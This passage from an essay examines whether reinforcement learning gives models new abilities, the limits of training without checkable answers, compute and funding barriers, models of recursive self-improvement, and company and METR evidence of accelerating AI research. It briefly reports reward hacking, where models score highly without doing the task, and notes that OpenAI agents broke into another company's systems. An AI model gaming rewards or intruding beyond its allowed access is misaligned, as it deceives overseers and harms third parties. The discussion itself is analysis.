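| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model, before this training, solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In one set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of them. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but did not give it fundamentally new ones.

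The base model could have reached some of its correct answers by guessing. Answers in that mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to any given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. After they removed questions that were easy to guess and set aside one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of the remaining six problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible.

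Even if they are right, better pass@1 is a gain. An accountant has no use for a chatbot that gets one tax return right in 256 attempts unless she has a way to identify the correct one. The base model's limit also differs from the human limit. A model trained on the writing of millions of people might occasionally produce a proof that none of them wrote, and further training could make it do so more often.

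Several studies support the sceptical view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. But in a longer experiment, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the study describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's final outputs rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

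### Evidence for new abilities

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report the clearest counterexample. They adapted Manufactoria, a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. They created new puzzles and a new programming language for the game, so the model they tested couldn't have seen either before. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts.

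Ordinary training failed because every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues then gave each program partial credit based on the share of tests it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. Performance barely changed for roughly another 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

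Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model could never succeed. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a puzzle would still have an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row. But this model failed 128 times on each of 100 test puzzles, or 12,800 times in all, so any ability it started with must have been very slight.

Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier study, ProRL, in which long training enabled a model that had been poor at letter puzzles to solve a wider range of them. Their own models were still weak at tasks that required a very different strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found large gains on separate mathematical skills but near-zero accuracy in most tests that required a new approach.

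Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past the problem of all-wrong groups by giving models a few worked solutions first. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve and had a teacher supply the reasoning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The models clearly gained something new, but the experiment can't show that a model can discover such solutions alone, because these models had a teacher's help.

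Researchers also disagree about whether a model that knows the separate steps can learn to combine them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can, because practice on the steps lets the model produce long solutions that were absent before. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so a test of 256 attempts will almost certainly include no successes. If training raises accuracy on each step to 95%, the model will complete the whole solution 36% of the time. Whether that is a new ability or an improved old one is partly a matter of definition.

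But other experiments suggest that knowing the steps isn't always enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had the separate skills learned to combine them only if its earlier training had included some simple combinations. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports a similar result for three small language models. Some could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. A modest number of examples was enough for them to start improving.

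*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, then trained it further by rewarding correct answers. This further training reduced the range of pictures the network could get right in several attempts when it used the common digits. Using the rare digits widened that range at first, but the network later began to forget the common ones.

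They found a similar trade-off in language models. In subjects where a model is already good, such as mathematics, it has a lot to forget, and this can hide its gains on hard problems. The gains are easier to see on unfamiliar puzzles, where it has little to forget. This fits both Yue's results on mathematics and Sun's on robot puzzles.

Ordinary training probably mostly improves what a model can already do, but a model can probably learn new procedures when something helps it reach its first successes. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) agrees that longer or better-ordered training can go further, but argues that the base model still sets the limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that finding new kinds of solution requires other methods, including search and tools. Most of these experiments used small models and far less training than leading companies can afford, so their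 results may not apply to a system like Astra.

### When nobody can check the answer

Self-play, proof search and reinforcement learning can take a system beyond human level only if it has a signal of success that doesn't depend on human ability. The rules of Go, proof-checkers and well-designed program tests all provide one. Averaging doesn't need such a signal, but it mostly recovers what people already know.

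If the training signal is a person's opinion, a system can improve only as long as that person can tell better answers from worse ones. The system may still come to do things the person couldn't, since people can recognise a good joke they couldn't have written. But if two answers are both too difficult for the person to judge, their preference may depend on which one sounds more convincing.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) surveys possible replacements for human judges. Developers can train a second model to predict people's ratings, ask another language model to mark the answers, or reward a model for being confident or giving consistent answers. These methods are cheaper than asking a person each time, but a model can learn to get high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

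Rewarding consistency has the same weakness as voting. Suppose a model repeats the myth about tax bands 60% of the time and answers correctly the other 40%. If training rewards whichever answer is more common, the model will learn to repeat the myth every time and will appear more consistent. Only evidence from outside the model could correct the error.

A system could also invent its own problems and build its own simulated environments. Yang and colleagues describe a final stage in which the system's tasks, rewards and abilities develop together, but they present this as an ideal. They warn that the system and its evaluator could adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stops improving or gets worse.

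*SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on checkable answers a "bottleneck of verifiability". Many tasks without an answer key still have measurable results, so the bottleneck affects fewer tasks than the phrase may suggest. A persuasion system can learn from whether people donate, even if nobody understands why its arguments work. Events eventually show whether forecasts were right, and clinical trials show whether drugs work.

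These results can take years and cost a lot of money, so the lack of a quick signal is often a practical barrier rather than a theoretical one. The problem is deeper when people disagree about the standard itself, as they do about which of two novels is better or what someone morally ought to do. It isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to surpass people on such questions.

Software can check immediately that the figures in an accountant's tax return for a client add up, but an inspector may take years to challenge a doubtful deduction, or may never look at it. If the accountant decides not to ask the client about a suspicious payment, she may never find out whether that was a mistake, and a machine trained on her files would lack that information too.

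## Estimates of the practical barriers

No known law of nature stops AI at the human level, but building a superintelligent machine could still take more chips, electricity, data, money or time than anyone can supply. Companies and governments could also decide not to build one. None of these barriers had stopped progress by November 2026. Whether one of them does so soon depends largely on how much AI can speed up AI research, which gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas.

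### Chips and electricity

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown more slowly, doubling every seven months since 2022, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

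The two rates can't both continue forever. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold, the run's share of that stock rises by about 36% a year. A share that started at 1% would reach 100% after about fifteen years, unless developers made training runs last longer.

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips. An H100 chip working at 40% of its full speed completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take 58 million of them. Those chips would draw about 40 gigawatts, roughly the output of forty large nuclear reactors. Chips ten times as efficient would need 4 gigawatts, which is still a lot to connect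 in one place.

By some measures, extra compute also improves language models very little. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out how slowly their errors fall with scale. Early studies found that the error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, which would take nine years if compute grew 4.5-fold a year. But prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness, because small reductions in it have come with large gains in what chatbots can do.

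*METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, but predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer who spends 1% of the budget on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold without much trouble, but one who already spends 50% can only double it before using up the budget.

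### Data, money and time

Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that developers would run out of useful public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Problems with checkable answers are another source of training material, though not for every subject. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text is probably a one-time gain, but that developers could keep producing new exercises for reinforcement learning, perhaps with AI's help.

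A lack of money may limit AI progress before a lack of ideas does. The revenue of leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but most of what they spend comes from investors. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year, a run would cost $2.2 trillion after seven years, about 2% of what the world produces in a year. After eleven years, it would cost more than the world's entire annual output. Investors would presumably have stopped funding larger runs by then.

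Using AI for research costs money too. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that the median researcher there spent almost nothing a day on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. At that rate, 230 working days would cost $138,000.

Experiments take time as well as money. Training a large model can take months, and developers try out many ideas before the final run. One estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' collection is that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If a new model takes nine months of research and three of training, instant research would cut the total from twelve months to three, making progress four times as fast. Any further speedup would require shorter training.

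In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the compute, the same chips can finish in half the time. Developers have often used such savings to train larger models, but they could choose shorter runs instead.

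### A model of diminishing returns

An AI system that does research could loosen several of these limits if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than the added difficulty slows it down.

A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives some idea of what an improvement costs. So far, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. It also had six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that may clear the low branches quickly and then add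 little.

A simple model shows what happens if AI does all the research. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let I be the total amount of research done so far. The number r is how many times S doubles when I doubles once, so S is proportional to I^r.

To double S, researchers have to multiply I by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But doubling S also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do each month on the same chips. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

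2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | the same time | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 31 years | 1,023 years |

Diminishing returns don't rule out an acceleration. At r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but twice as much research gets done each month, so the doublings come faster. If r is below 1, progress slows but never stops, and it could still pass the human level if that level were only a few doublings away.

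At r = 2 the model also predicts infinitely many doublings within three and a half years, which can't happen, so at least one of its assumptions would have to fail before then. It assumes that r never changes, that software has no maximum efficiency, that AI needs no human help, and that research effort always grows in step with the software.

### What limited compute does to the model

The assumption about research effort is especially doubtful. Suppose doubling S multiplies useful research by 2^a instead of 2, where a is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if r × a is greater than 1.

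One reason a might be low is that research is hard to do in parallel. Twice as many researchers rarely get twice as much done, because some duplicate each other's work and some wait for others' results. If doubling their number produces only 1.6 times as much useful research, a is 0.68. With r at 1.2, each doubling would then take 11% longer than the last instead of 11% less time. However, an estimate of r based on the growth of human research teams already includes some of this waste, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

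A shortage of compute for experiments could be worse. If every idea needs a test and the chips can run only a fixed number of tests, adding AI researchers doesn't speed up progress, so a is zero and each doubling takes longer than the last, whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson's point about efficiency applies here too, since better software may let the same chips run more tests if small experiments reliably predict how large models behave.

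Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they often aren't, because algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until developers have more compute. But researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because they expected to have larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

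A similar problem arises when AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, and further improvements to that process won't help much. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls because AI can't improve the remaining part.

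Nobody knows how far AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an attempt to estimate this from changes in the prices of labour and compute, but the results were inconclusive.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and cause a runaway acceleration without more chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates about a 60% chance that better software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on a parameter, r, which the paper puts at about 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling of software takes 2.8 times as long as the one before if r is 0.4, and 0.6 times as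 long if r is 3.6.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges include values above and below 1, so the data are compatible with both a runaway acceleration and a gradual slowdown. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the measures of research input and progress are very imperfect.

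Thorstad doubts that the returns are anywhere near high enough. Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of AI systems was doubling every 18 months, in line with computer hardware. At that rate, it would have grown about ten-billion-fold in fifty years, which is hard to believe. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad thinks that rapidly improving hardware has instead produced smaller and smaller gains in intelligence over the last fifty years.

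The history of computer chess partly supports him. Hardware improved exponentially, but programs' Elo ratings rose at a fairly steady pace. However, a steady rise in rating is also exponential if strength is measured by the ratio of expected scores. Whether returns to intelligence are diminishing therefore depends partly on how one measures intelligence. The r model avoids some of this difficulty by measuring software by the compute it saves, but it still requires an assumption about how those savings affect research.

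Thorstad's argument is strongest against anyone who takes rapid growth for granted. It doesn't show that r is below 1, though the estimates above don't show that r is above 1 either. *Rebooting the singularity* defends, on theoretical and empirical grounds, the possibility of rapid progress against recent philosophical critics.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic also says that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

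All these figures are self-reported, and most measure activity. The accountant's office could file eight times as many pages without doing eight times as much accounting. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found in May that one of Anthropic's reports didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR later concluded that another report, published in August, understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

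### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

The first number corresponds to r and is estimated at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

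To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Claude models 16 points apart. The older one came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 47%, rather than the 100% the simple model assumed. Each doubling would take about 36% longer than the one before.

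Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and the estimates of software progress they list range widely, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the required gain would fall to about 7% a point, which is less than the engineers' reports imply. But the engineers probably exaggerated. If Claude made them only twice as productive, the gain was about 4% a point, which is below even that lower requirement. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of AI on research has been increasing, so their result describes the recent past better than the future.

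They add that an acceleration might be largely confined to work whose results are easy to check. The engineer might then see his test scores rise sharply while the accountant notices little change in her office.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than Cunningham and colleagues found. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Extrapolating from benchmarks would suggest about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. Naam admits that the two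 sets of tasks aren't equivalent, but the difference is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a forecast of what AI can do in a laboratory.

### Has progress sped up?

Naam also saw no sign in September that the overall pace of AI progress had risen. Two months later METR published evidence that it had, at least inside one company. Its researchers had spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

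In May, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a recent jump in one measure might be due to an unusually large increase in compute that couldn't last. METR, however, was later confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with wide uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former rate.

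Naam and METR were partly looking at different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't test those models, so they can't check the most important part of the evidence.

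Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reasons for caution:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Without those details, readers have to take METR's judgement on trust, though the reason for secrecy may be sound. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive.

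The speed-up doesn't prove that the feedback can sustain itself, because a useful tool could double the pace of research once and then leave it at the new level. Testing this would require a company to stop adding staff and chips and see whether progress kept accelerating, which no company has tried. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

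The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas disagree with some of the optimists about what the faster pace means. They accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it now requires more research spending, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* They think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in effect, that people could have said the same about mathematics shortly before AI became very good at it. He also thinks AI research contains many neglected ideas that a persistent machine could work through. He may be right, but a check exposes a wrong proof within minutes, whereas it may take an expensive experiment to show that an idea about training is wrong.

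### Decisions to slow down

People can also hold AI back on purpose. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems. In September it paused further work on its most capable models after another incident, and it later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. METR's finding that Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace covers the weeks before and after his appeal.

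A short pause makes little difference to a long trend. If some measure of AI doubles every four months, two weeks without progress leave it about 8% lower than it would have been. The pause also doesn't make the next improvement harder to find, and competitors can use the time to catch up.

Public opposition could last longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years. Deliberate restraint, the obstacle Chalmers considered most likely, could last indefinitely, but only if people who could build the machines kept choosing not to.

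### When a practical barrier is as good as a theoretical one

Rising compute requirements aren't a problem as long as the money or chips to meet them increase just as fast. Suppose each step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last. While the stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, developers can take a step about every two years. But AI spending can outgrow the economy only until it reaches the largest share of the economy that people will allow. If compute then grew by 3% a year, the next step would take 78 years.

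The barrier would still be a practical one, but nobody alive today would see it overcome. How much this matters depends on how many steps remain. Developers could reach superintelligence before they run short of money if it is one step away, but ten steps would take almost 800 years at the slower rate. Nobody knows how many steps remain, and cheaper chips or better algorithms could reduce the cost of each one.

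A practical barrier can also rule out one method without ruling out the goal. Simulating the whole of evolution would take far more computing power than anyone has, but AI developers found other ways to make machines that prove theorems and write programs. Engineers can also cite the brain as proof that human-level thinking needs very little power, but they have no such example for a mind far above the human level and can't say how little power one could run on.
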